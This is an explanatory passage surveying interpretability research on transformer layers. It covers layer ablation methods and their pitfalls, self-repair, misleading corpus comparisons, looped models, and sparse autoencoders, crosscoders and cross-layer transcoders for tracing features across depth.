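Liu and colleagues first measured the angle by which each layer turns the residual stream. In Pythia 410M, the first and last layers turned it by nearly 90 degrees, and the middle layers turned it by small, similar angles. For 0.4% of tokens, mostly the first token of a document, the middle layers hardly turned the stream at all, probably because a massive activation had made the stream vector so long. In deeper Pythia models, each middle layer turned the stream less, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. They take this as evidence against compositional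 assembly, in which the additional layers would do new kinds of work.

The other two possibilities predict different benefits from extra depth. Suppose each of ℓ layers makes 1/ℓ of the total change, with its own random error of size ε/ℓ. Independent errors add up in squares:

squared total error = ℓ × (ε/ℓ)² = ε²/ℓ

Near its minimum, a model's loss (its average prediction error) rises with the square of the error in its final vector. The part of the loss that depends on depth should therefore fall as 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the number of layers, so doubling ℓ halves it. For a smooth path, the team's theory predicts a much faster fall, as 1/ℓ³, once training is complete. Experiments with small networks supported both predictions.

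The team estimated the exponent for language models by fitting a formula to about 200 training results from DeepMind's Chinchilla project, with separate terms for width, depth and the amount of data. The depth exponent was 1.2 ± 0.3, close to the value for ensemble averaging. This alone doesn't rule out a smooth path, because the small networks also had an exponent near 1 on smooth paths when they were undertrained, and language models usually stop training while their loss is still falling. Better evidence is that neighbouring layers' writes point in quite different directions, whereas successive steps along a smooth path would point almost the same way.

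Liu and colleagues suggest that layers may still form stages with different functions, with averaging inside each stage. In one example, they gave Pythia 12B the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", disrupted the embeddings of the landmark's name, and then restored the original residual stream at one token and layer at a time. Restoring it could bring back the answer "Seattle" in two groups of layers, an earlier one at the tokens of the name and a later one at "downtown".

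### Computation that needs several layers

Averaging would be easiest if the layers ignored one another. Kim and Lim measured how far real layers are from that. Let g₁(h) and g₂(h) be what two layers write when they receive h. Running both gives:

h + g₁(h) + g₂(h + g₁(h))

Without layer 1, layer 2 would have written g₂(h). The part of its write that appears only when both layers run is the difference, which Kim and Lim call the connected component:

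U = g₂(h + g₁(h)) − g₂(h)

U also equals the output with both layers, minus the output with each layer alone, plus the input. In the toy model from the start of this section, g₁(h) = 1, g₂(h) = h² and the input is h = 1. The output is 6 with both layers, 2 with either one alone and 1 with neither, so U = 6 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 3. Calculating U directly also gives 3, because layer 2 writes 4 after layer 1 has run and 1 without it.

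For three layers, the part that no smaller set of layers can produce is the output of all three, minus the outputs of the three pairs, plus the outputs of the three single layers, minus the input. To compare models, Kim and Lim divide the length of U by the length of the last layer's actual write. In the toy model this gives 3/4. The ratio can exceed 1, so it isn't a share of the write.

They tracked this ratio during the training of five Pythia models, OLMo 1B and Amber 7B, for groups of two to six neighbouring layers. It grew in all 35 combinations of model and group size, and grew most in the larger groups. The table shows four of the models. The starting point is the untrained model for Pythia and the earliest published checkpoint for OLMo and Amber.

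| Model | Two layers, start | Two layers, end | Six layers, start | Six layers, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 1.40 |
| OLMo 1B | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 1.08 |
| Amber 7B | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.37 |

Kim and Lim then subtracted the connected component from the stream just after the last layer of each group. As a control, they subtracted a random vector of the same length. Removing the connected component did more damage in all 35 cases. For groups of three layers in Pythia 6.9B, it multiplied perplexity by 809, compared with 2 for the random vector. In Amber 7B, the factors were only 1.8 and 1.05.

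But a random vector is a weak control, because most directions in a residual stream with thousands of dimensions probably matter little to the model. A stricter test would remove an equally long piece of what the layers write independently of one another. In a few cases, the control also damaged the model too much to be informative. For groups of six layers in Pythia 6.9B, the random vector alone multiplied perplexity by 898.

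The results show that neighbouring layers depend on one another, but not that they do different jobs, because layers that refine a shared estimate also depend on one another. For example, if the stream starts at 2 and two identical layers each move it halfway to a target of 10, the first adds 4 and the second adds 2. Without the first, the second would have added 4, so U is 2 − 4 = −2, and the ratio is 1. The ratio stays exactly 1 with more such layers. In the trained Pythia models, the ratios for groups of three to six layers are about 0.5 to 1.4, a range that includes 1.

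Swapping two identical layers changes nothing, even though each depends on the other. Real models can therefore tolerate swaps, as Lad and colleagues found, and still have the strong dependence between layers that Kim and Lim measured. The evidence so far fits a compromise between the two readings, in which groups of layers have different functions and the layers within a group refine one another's output. Kim and Lim tested only neighbouring layers, so dependence between distant layers remains largely unmeasured.

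### Models that reuse their layers

Some recent models, called looped models, are designed to run the same block of layers several times, often with separate layers before and after the loop. Sun and colleagues found that repeating one middle layer severely degraded the performance of a model that had not been trained with repeated layers. Looped models, by contrast, repeat a whole block and are trained to do so.

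Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, studied four looped language models, mostly on school maths problems. In three of them, each layer's output settled to a nearly constant value after enough loops. Different layers settled to different values, so the residual stream repeated the same cycle with each loop.

The stages also tended to repeat in every loop. In Ouro 1.4B, which was trained with loops from the start, the pattern of attention mixing in each loop resembled that of a whole Llama model. In ordinary models converted into looped ones, the layers before and after the loop handled the first and last stages, and the loop repeated the middle ones. Huginn was an exception and matched no ordinary model. Blayney and colleagues attribute this to its normalising the residual stream at every layer, which prevents massive activations.

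Each of Ouro's loops could have done something new, but training produced a full set of stages in each one. This suggests that the order of the stages is useful in itself and not just a side effect of having many layers. Ouro was the only model that didn't settle, and its stages drifted when it ran for more loops than in training.

*Learning from Recurrence* (2026) uses the differences between layers to choose which layers of an existing model to loop. It loops a middle region, where the angle between successive streams has become stable, and leaves the input and output layers outside the loop. This is consistent with the deletion experiments, in which the first and last layers were the hardest to replace.

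### Models with a different residual connection

Other designs change how layers pass on what they write to the residual stream, which complicates the interventions. In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained a 781-million-parameter model with four parallel residual streams, similar to the widened stream of DeepSeek-V4. They removed two streams at a layer, restored one of them, and measured how much of the damage this repaired.

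Streams 0 and 2 could largely replace each other, since restoring either one repaired 75 to 81% of the damage. Streams 1 and 3 also held similar representations, but restoring stream 3 repaired 82% of the damage and restoring stream 1 only 67%. Similarity therefore did not reliably predict whether one stream could replace another, and the same was true of layers in Amber 7B.

*Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) examined three multi-stream designs in a 28-layer model and found that, after training, each layer passed the streams on almost unmixed. In such a model, what a layer writes may stay mostly in the streams that first received it.

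Attention Residuals, the scheme behind Kimi K3, uses a softmax to set how much each layer takes from every earlier output (*Depth Memory*, 2026). Deleting a layer is still simple in the full version, because later layers average the outputs that remain. But *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* uses a version that needs fewer resources, which first adds up the outputs within a block and then weights the sum as a whole. Deleting one layer changes this sum, which can change the weight of every other layer in the block. A researcher then has to either let the model recompute the weights or hold them at their original values, as Peng and colleagues did with the matrices that mix their streams. Recomputing the weights measures everything that changes when the layer is missing, while holding them fixed isolates the effect of losing its output.

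## How the choice of test changes which layers look important

A researcher testing a layer's importance must choose how to score the model's answers, which texts to use, and what to substitute for the layer's contribution to the residual stream. Each choice can change which layers appear to matter, even within one model.

### Scoring answers and generating them

In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed one layer at a time from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B and tested the models on MMLU. They scored the answers in three ways. Two use only the probabilities the model assigns to the given answers, and in the third, the model generates text until it reaches a final answer.

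With both likelihood methods, accuracy fell mainly when the team removed one of the first layers. When the model had to generate its answer, removing middle and deep layers also caused substantial drops.

For example, suppose a model gives the correct option, B, a probability of 70% and the other three options 10% each. After a layer is removed, B has 4%, the others have 2% each, and the remaining 90% goes to tokens that aren't options. Likelihood scoring still counts the answer as correct, because B is more likely than A, C or D. But if the model has to write its answer, it will probably write something else.

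Song and colleagues conclude that multi-step reasoning and long-range consistency need the full depth of the network. Their result could also have a simpler explanation, that small errors add up over a long answer. Comparing short and long generated answers to the same questions would help distinguish the two explanations.

The scoring method also complicates their comparison of tasks. They report that knowledge and retrieval depend mostly on early layers, and reasoning on middle and deep ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing an early layer cut accuracy by up to 0.3 on HellaSwag, a commonsense test, and by up to 0.8 on a task that involves looking up stored values, while removing a later layer made little difference. In Qwen3 8B, removing a single layer, such as 6, 23 or 35, cut accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by more than 0.5 in the worst cases. But they scored the first two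 tasks by likelihood and GSM8K by generation. On MathQA, a maths test scored by likelihood, the largest losses were only 0.06 to 0.08, although removing middle layers also lowered accuracy. So the task seems to matter, but the scoring probably explains part of the contrast with GSM8K.

### When two corpora contain different tokens

Another common test disturbs the same layers on two collections of text and compares the harm. Disturbing the early layers may do more harm on maths than on ordinary prose even if those layers don't specialise in maths. *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade as Depth Specialization* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the cause can be something as trivial as the number of spaces.

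They compared GSM8K solutions with Wikitext, a corpus of encyclopedia articles. In either the first or the last third of the layers, they replaced each layer's output h with 0.8h + 0.2h̄, where h̄ is the average output at that position across the corpus. They then checked whether the model's top prediction matched the token three places ahead. Damage is the resulting loss of accuracy, and the measure of specialisation is a difference of differences:

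interaction = (early damage on maths − early damage on prose) − (late damage on maths − late damage on prose)

A positive value means that the first difference is larger than the second. It doesn't by itself show that maths suffers more than prose, because both differences can be negative. The value was positive in all five models they tested. For Qwen2.5 7B, they then split it by the type of token to be predicted:

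| Tokens to be predicted | Interaction |
|---|---|
| All | +0.0253 |
| Whitespace | +0.518 |
| Content words | −0.008 |
| Numbers | −0.018 |
| Punctuation | −0.098 |
| Function words, such as "the" | −0.026 |
| All except whitespace | −0.025 |

Only whitespace has a positive interaction. In "The answer is 9", the tokenizer makes the space before the number a separate token, so maths solutions contain many of these spaces. Disturbing the late layers made Qwen predict a space at about 70% of positions in GSM8K, whatever the correct token was. Across three models, disturbing these layers raised accuracy on GSM8K whitespace from about 0.02 to between 0.79 and 0.95. The late damage, measured as lost accuracy, was therefore strongly negative, and subtracting it produced a large positive interaction. In Wikitext, the disturbed models mostly predicted a comma or "and", so their accuracy on spaces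 changed much less.

The overall result depends on how common whitespace is. It makes up 8.1% of the predicted tokens in GSM8K and 2.5% in Wikitext, or 5.3% in the two combined. Applying the combined mix to both corpora gives:

0.053 × 0.518 + 0.947 × (−0.025) ≈ 0.027 − 0.023 = 0.004

The apparent specialisation shrinks from 0.025 to 0.004. With these values, it would change sign at a whitespace share of about 4.6%. Using Wikitext's own mix makes it negative in Qwen and Llama, but not in Gemma.

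Li and colleagues also offer a way to spot risky comparisons using only the tokenizer, before running a model. They rate a pair of corpora as high-risk if their whitespace shares differ by at least 4.5 percentage points, their average token lengths differ by at least half a character, and their overall mixes of token types differ enough. They rate a pair as low-risk if the whitespace shares differ by at most 2 points and the average token lengths by at most 0.35 characters. They put source code in a separate category because its line breaks and indentation carry meaning.

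The team tried the screen on three new pairs of corpora with three models each, and all nine results fell in their predicted ranges. They had chosen those ranges after seeing earlier results, so they call the test exploratory. Among the pairs rated high- or medium-risk, all 14 positive interactions turned negative without whitespace.

For any comparison of this kind, they recommend reporting the mix of token types, measuring the effect separately for each type, and recomputing the overall effect with the same mix for both corpora. If a positive effect remains, the next step is to split the tokens by whether the undisturbed model predicts them correctly. A disturbance mostly removes correct predictions, so a corpus that starts with more of them can lose more. In a separate next-token test, five models showed a small positive effect on content words, but it fell to about zero once the team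 matched the two corpora on the undisturbed model's accuracy.

These results don't refute the evidence that layers differ. The main result concerns one kind of mild disturbance and predictions three tokens ahead, which language models aren't normally trained to make. Blending in another text's activations instead of the average nearly eliminated the whitespace effect. Tests with a fixed answer, such as completing a fact, are also less prone to this problem. The negative value for the other tokens could reflect some other difference between the corpora, so it isn't good evidence that late layers specialise in maths.

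### What to put in a layer's place

Removing a layer by passing the residual stream on unchanged is a form of zero ablation, since it sets the layer's update to the stream to zero. The usual alternatives are mean ablation, which substitutes the layer's average update over a set of texts, and resample ablation, which substitutes its update from another text.

Suppose a layer writes 11 for texts about an Italian landmark and 9 for texts about a French one, and both kinds of text are equally common. Later layers favour "Rome" if the value is above 10 and "Paris" if it is below.

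| Ablation | The layer writes | What the damage reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Loss of the country and of the usual value of about 10 |
| Mean | 10 | Loss of the country only |
| Resample | 9 or 11, at random | Loss of the country, plus a wrong country half the time |

In this example, zero ablation gives later layers a value they never received in training, so they might fail even on a text where the country doesn't matter. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also says there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral, and repeats its main experiments with mean ablation. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), a reduced model needed more components to keep its performance when the others were set to zero than when they were set to their mean.

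*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates two kinds of damage from replacing a component's output. Deletion is the loss of information about the text, and spoofing is the harm from inserting misleading or inconsistent information. To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace the output with the same constant on every text, chosen to do the least damage on average. No replacement that ignores the text can do better on average, because a random replacement's expected damage is an average over constants, and the best constant is at least as good as that average.

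The test used GPT-2 small and sentences such as one in which John gives a drink to Mary. For the median attention head or MLP, replacing the output with the best constant did only 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resampling. So on this task, most of the damage measured by the standard methods came from the replacement value, not from the missing information. Finding the best constant requires extra optimisation, but mean ablation takes little compute and is usually a better default than zero ablation.

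Another control is a random change of the same size as the ablation, as in Kim and Lim's experiments. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) uses such changes in a vision model, matching the ablation's norm and position. If the random change does as much harm as the ablation, the result doesn't show that the layer's content matters.

### When later layers compensate

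Ablation can also make a layer look less important than it is, because later layers may compensate for its removal. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family as it completed factual statements. They compared each layer's direct effect, which is what its output adds to the logit of the predicted token, with the total change in that logit after ablation. For most layers the total change was smaller, even though removing a layer also disrupts the later layers that use its output. When they ablated one attention layer, a later one often contributed more, and late MLPs that normally lower the top token's logit lowered it less. For middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

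Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the same effect for single attention heads on ordinary text:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3, which is called self-repair. Researchers have found self-repair in several model families, but its size varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so ablating the head raised the correct token's logit.

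Part of the cause is normalisation. Removing a head's output often reduces the residual stream's norm, and the final normalisation layer then scales up what remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they warn that the figure is rough. Zero ablation changed the stream's norm the most, which is another reason to avoid it.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that "repair" is the wrong description, because the compensating components were already counteracting the ablated one. Suppose an early component adds 1 to the correct logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the first also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3, even though no other component has taken over the first one's role.

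To test this idea, they varied the strength λ of a signal that one or two neurons carry in a true-or-false task, from its normal value (1) through none (0) to fully reversed (−1). If later components were backups that switch on after a loss, their contributions should stay flat and then jump. Instead they followed a straight line:

contribution = a + γλ

Of the 81 later components, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative in 52 of these, meaning that the component opposed the signal. The experiment covered four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters but only one task, so other tasks might still involve true backups.

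A component can play a large role even if removing it does little damage. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in GPT-2 small, removing the three main heads that copy the right name to the output lowered the model's preference for that name by only 0.28, from 2.57. Removing eight known backup heads as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' separate effects. The paper's method finds such backups by measuring how much each head's ablation effect grows once the main heads are gone. It ranked a backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

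Compensation also varies with model size. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) ablated name-copying heads in six Pythia models and compared the models at the point where the removed heads had contributed 0.5 logits. The 410-million-parameter model made up the whole loss, while the 12-billion-parameter model still lost 0.38 logits. Ablation alone would make these heads seem useless in the small model and important in the large one, although their direct contribution was the same.

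When other layers fully compensate for a layer's removal, whether that layer counts as important depends on the purpose. Someone can remove it to make the model smaller, but an explanation of how the intact model reached its answer has to include it.

### Why cosine similarity is a poor substitute

Many studies avoid ablation and score a layer by how much it turns the residual stream:

score = 1 − cosine similarity between the layer's input and output

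*Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026) proves that a layer can have the lowest score in a model and still be indispensable. The proof relies on later layers amplifying a tiny change. Suppose the stream holds three numbers, (1, 0, 0). One layer changes the second number to 0.01, which gives that layer a score of about 0.00005. A later layer multiplies that number by 1,000, and the model's answer depends on the result. If a layer instead changed the third number to 1, it would score about 0.29, even if no later layer used that number.

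Something similar happens in real models. Layer 16 of OLMo, an open model, has a very low score, but removing it cut accuracy by an average of 66% across ten datasets. Across the middle layers of three models, higher scores were only loosely associated with larger losses of accuracy, with correlations of −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo.

The score also gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases, but exact agreement is a strict standard, since a random order of 28 layers would be wrong 96.4% of the time. The share of cases with substantial errors, 53.6%, is a fairer measure.

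Hinostroza and colleagues propose measuring the loss of accuracy directly, after subtracting the accuracy of random guessing:

relevance = 1 − (accuracy without the layer − chance) / (accuracy of the full model − chance)

If guessing scores 25%, the full model 65% and the model without the layer 45%, the layer's relevance is 1 − (45 − 25)/(65 − 25), or 0.5. Relevance takes much longer to compute than cosine similarity because the model has to be run again without each layer. Choosing a quarter of Llama 3 8B's layers to remove took 4.6 hours on average using relevance, compared with about 9 minutes using cosine similarity.

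Scoring layers by accuracy changes some earlier conclusions. With cosine similarity, a layer's relevance looks much the same for every task, but removing layer 14 of OLMo lowers accuracy by about 41% on a maths dataset and 1% on a coding one. Gromov and colleagues found that accuracy on HellaSwag fell as soon as they began pruning, which suggested that the task needs nearly all of a model's layers. When Hinostroza and colleagues chose which layers to remove by accuracy instead, Llama 3 8B stayed above 75% on HellaSwag with 22% of its layers gone.

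But measuring accuracy after removing a layer is still a form of zero ablation, and self-repair and the scoring method can affect its results just as much. It shows how well a model can do a particular task without the layer. This is useful for pruning, but it reveals only part of what the layer does.

### Checks for a claim about one layer

A claim that a particular layer performs a particular function is much more convincing if it passes these checks:

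1. The effect appears both when the researcher compares answer probabilities and when the model generates its answer. If it appears in only one, the claim should be limited to that setting.
2. Any texts being compared have a similar mix of tokens to predict, and the intact model is about equally accurate on them.
3. The effect survives mean or resample ablation as well as deletion, and is larger than that of a random change of the same size.
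4. If removing the layer does little harm, the researcher has also measured its direct effect and looked for layers that become more important without it.
5. The layer matters more for the function in question than for unrelated tasks.

A large effect on accuracy isn't enough to show what a layer does. OLMo's layer 16 clearly matters, but the loss of accuracy on ten varied datasets suggests a role more general than a single skill. A good next test would be to replace what the layer adds to the residual stream with its average. If accuracy recovered, later layers would mainly depend on the constant part of that addition rather than the part that varies with the text.

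## Finding features that persist or change across layers

To find out what information a layer handles, researchers commonly use sparse autoencoders, which split its activations into features that people can often label, such as "US states" or "verbs of advocacy". Each autoencoder usually covers one layer, so if the residual stream carries a feature through ten layers, ten autoencoders find it separately and nothing connects the copies. Several newer methods treat the copies as one feature, which makes a computation easier to trace but can hide some of its steps.

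### One autoencoder per layer

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has an encoder, which turns a stream vector x into a long list f of feature activations, and a decoder, which rebuilds x from that list:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and there are many more features than dimensions. Training minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty on feature activations, so that only a few features are active on each token. Some versions replace ReLU with TopK, which keeps the k largest activations, or JumpReLU, which keeps those above a learned threshold.

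*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical model. Two features persist through five layers, and the model combines them into a third feature, which is present in the last three layers. Separate SAEs for each layer would find 2 × 5 + 3 = 13 features, although only three are distinct, and most of the causal links between the 13 would connect copies of the same feature. Training also involves randomness, so one SAE may split a feature that the next layer's SAE leaves whole.

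### Ways to link the copies

| Method | What a feature reads | What it helps reconstruct | When copies count as one feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs, matched afterwards | One layer | The same layer | Their vectors are similar |
| One SAE for all layers | Any layer, one at a time | The same layer | They share a direction |
| Crosscoder | All layers together | All layers | They are active on the same tokens |
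| Cross-layer transcoder | One layer | MLP outputs at that layer and later ones | One early feature can predict the later outputs |

In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) matched features across layers while building a suite of SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models. They took the dot product of an early feature's decoder vector with each later feature's encoder vector, which measures how strongly the early feature's direction would activate the later one. They treated the best match as a duplicate, but this method finds a best match even for a feature that the model has dropped by the later layer. They used it only to choose starting weights for multi-layer dictionaries, and they list matching persistent features as an open problem.

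Lindsey and colleagues trace the idea of training one SAE on all layers to earlier work by Yun and colleagues. A shared SAE removes the need to match features between layers, but if a feature's direction rotates from one layer to the next, the SAE treats it as several features. A crosscoder can represent it as one feature, because each crosscoder feature has a single activation but a separate decoder vector for every layer.

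### The crosscoder loss

If aₗ is the activation vector at layer l, Lindsey and colleagues compute a single list of features from all layers and use it to reconstruct each one:

f = ReLU(Σₗ W_enc,ₗ aₗ + b_enc)

âₗ = W_dec,ₗ f + b_dec,ₗ

loss = Σₗ ‖aₗ − âₗ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ (Σₗ ‖dᵢ,ₗ‖)

Here fᵢ is the activation of feature i, dᵢ,ₗ is its decoder vector for layer l, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the decoder norms in the penalty, the crosscoder could shrink every activation and lengthen the decoder vectors to compensate.

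Suppose a crosscoder feature has a decoder vector of norm 1 at each of nine layers. The norms add up to 9, so the feature receives the same sparsity penalty as nine equally active SAE features. Joining the nine vectors into one long vector would give a norm of only √9, or 3. Lindsey and colleagues prefer the sum for finding layer-specific features and for comparing a crosscoder with separate SAEs.

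The residual stream grows with depth, so squared error gives late layers more weight. Suppose the stream has norm 10 at an early layer and 100 at a late one, and the reconstruction is off by 10% of the norm at both. The squared errors are 1 and 100. Improving the late reconstruction from 10% to 9% lowers the loss by 19, while making the early one perfect lowers it by only 1. Training would therefore result in nearly all the features being used for the late layer.

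Rescaling each layer to the same typical norm before training solves this. It also makes decoder norms comparable across layers. Without it, a feature could appear to strengthen with depth only because the residual stream's norm grows. Rescaling doesn't remove massive activations, so *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also discarded tokens whose norm at any layer exceeded 20 times the average.

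### How many layers a feature spans

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on all layers of an 18-layer model and plotted the decoder norms of individual features. Most features' norms peaked at one layer and fell on either side. Some fell abruptly, but many stayed substantial across most or all of the model. The features' decoder directions were much more stable across layers than chance would predict, but they drifted considerably even where the norm stayed high. Because of this drift, a single SAE for all layers would miss much of the features' persistence.

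When each feature was restricted to a window of consecutive layers, the loss fell steadily as the window widened from one layer to all of them, so the experiment found no natural span for a feature. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a much lower loss than 18 separate SAEs, so the layers must share a lot of structure. But the crosscoder needed about twice as much computation to reach the same loss.

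Decoder norms show where a feature helps with reconstruction, but not which layers the crosscoder reads to detect it. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, measured the second by setting one layer's input to zero at a time. If Sₗ is the average relative change in a feature's activation when layer l is missing:

functional coherence = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_L) / (largest Sₗ)

If removing each of three layers changes the activation by 80%, 40% and 40%, and no other layer has any effect, coherence is the total change divided by the largest, 1.6/0.8, or 2. In a crosscoder on eight layers of Pythia 410M, average coherence was about 2. The same ratio calculated from decoder norms was above 7.

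Demou and colleagues' measurement doesn't establish their conclusion that standard crosscoders largely fail to find cross-layer features. If a feature is present in eight layers, the crosscoder can read it from one and still reconstruct all eight. In a "weakly causal" crosscoder, each feature reads only one layer by design and reconstructs that layer and later ones, so every feature has a coherence of 1 however long it persists.

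In the same paper, the standard crosscoder's features performed worse than those of separate SAEs on six classification tasks with Pythia 410M. Their average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 47, compared with 65 for the SAEs. When Demou and colleagues built the weights for all layers from a shared set of components, the score rose to 74 but coherence stayed at about 2. Hiding random layers during training doubled coherence but lowered the score to 68. The improvement in classification therefore did not come from features reading more layers.

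### Feature types and reconstruction by depth

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found a rough ordering of features across the layers of an 18-layer model and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Many features in early layers respond to a particular token or a few related ones, and many in late layers promote a particular output. Features in the middle layers are more abstract and harder to label, as with attention heads.

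Automated interpretability scores could quantify this impression. McDougall and colleagues produced such scores by having a language model explain a feature from example texts, then use the explanation to predict which other texts activate it. They scored features at four layers of Gemma 3 1B and found that features active more often were slightly less interpretable. A comparison between layers should therefore match features by how often they are active, because differences in scores may otherwise reflect frequency rather than depth.

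Reconstruction quality varies much more clearly across layers. Zhuo and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder on the 36-layer Qwen3 8B and measured the share of variance in each MLP's output that the transcoder failed to explain. With ten active features per layer, the unexplained share was 5 to 12% in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15 to 19, about 25% near the end and under 4% in the last layer.

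The team then kept the total at 360 active features per token but let the number in each layer vary. Layer 16 received the most, 14.4 on average, and the last layer received 0.9. Reconstruction improved in 27 layers and worsened in the last nine. But in layers 15 to 19 the unexplained share fell by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points, so having too few active features was not the main reason these layers were hard to reconstruct. A concept that seems to be missing from a middle layer may be in the large part that the dictionary doesn't explain.

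### Tracing a computation

A transcoder resembles an SAE but predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it can stand in for the MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a feature reads the stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. If fₖ holds the activations of the features that read layer k, the predicted MLP output at layer l is:

ŷₗ = W₁→ₗ f₁ + W₂→ₗ f₂ + … + Wₗ→ₗ fₗ

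A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for a 36-layer model needs 36 × 37 / 2 = 666 decoder matrices, compared with 36 for separate transcoders. This is probably why Gemma Scope 2 provides SAEs and ordinary transcoders for every layer of five models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, but CLTs only for the two smallest.

Ameisen and colleagues use CLTs to draw attribution graphs, which trace how a model produced one output. They replace the MLPs with the CLT and add back its errors, so that every activation matches the original run. They also hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed. The input to each feature is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. These contributions are the links in the graph, and the team removes those that matter little for the output.

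In one example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG":

1. Before layer 13, features at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" respond to those words.
2. Attention carries the information to the last token. There, from layer 13 onwards, some features promote outputs with "A" as the second letter, and others promote outputs that start with "DA".
3. A group of "say DAG" features raises the logit for "DAG". The word features also raise it directly, through attention alone.

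To check the graph, the team reversed the sign of selected features in the original model. Reversing the features for one word weakened the features for its first letter, and reversing the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened those for "DA".

Cross-layer features make such graphs shorter. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT replaced them all with features in layer 1. But the separate transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other from layer to layer, which the CLT graph leaves out. If the model really works that way, the CLT graph is wrong about the mechanism.

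The CLT is also a much poorer substitute for the MLPs without the added errors. On prompts that the original model answered correctly with less than 80% confidence, the CLT's top prediction matched the original's only 50% of the time. A November 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still gives about 50% as the figure for full replacement.

### Are attention features spread across layers?

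Attribution graphs show what information attention moved, but not why a head attended where it did. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, "Aunt Sally" appears in a text and "Aunt" appears again later. The graph links the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show why the induction heads attended to that token.

In *Progress on Attention*, a 2025 research update, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues looked for features of attention itself. They first tested whether such features are spread across the heads of one layer. In one dictionary, each feature could combine the attention patterns of several heads, and in another it had to use a single head. The single-head dictionary usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and its features more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated.

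To test whether features are spread across layers, researchers trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the value vectors, which attention heads average and pass on, from layers 4 and 10 of an 18-layer model. An SAE trained on both layers needed about half as many active features as the two single-layer SAEs combined. That is roughly the reduction you'd expect if the two layers shared nearly all their features.

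This evidence is weaker than it looks. The team chose these layers because they had the clearest induction heads, so they may share more than most pairs of layers do. Both layers also read the same residual stream, so a feature that persists there could appear in both sets of value vectors even if the heads work independently. The comparison may also favour the joint SAE, because the team combined the single-layer errors by adding them and dividing by √2. If each error is an ordinary fraction of its layer's variance and the two variances are equal, the errors should be averaged, and dividing by √2 instead of 2 makes the separate SAEs look about 41% worse.

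Jermyn and colleagues describe the work as preliminary and say the main remaining problem is explaining why models attend where they do. Luger and colleagues have since made some progress on this with their crosscoder features, but they explain attention heads one example at a time.

### Can cross-layer transcoders take shortcuts?

The most serious objection to CLTs is that they can reproduce a model's outputs while skipping steps the model depends on. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange et al., 2026) shows this on a hand-built two-layer model that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of two inputs is true. The first layer computes the XORs and the second combines them.

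A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, but every active feature read the original inputs and none read the first layer's results. A graph from this CLT would show the answer being computed from the inputs in one step. Separate transcoders for each layer recovered both steps of the computation.

The sparsity penalty encourages the shortcut. CLTs usually penalise the norm of a feature's decoder vectors joined end to end. One feature that writes a vector of norm 1 to each of two layers adds about √2, or 1.4, to the penalty, while two separate features that each write such a vector to one layer add 2. If an early feature can predict the later output as well as a separate feature would, using it for both layers gives a smaller penalty.

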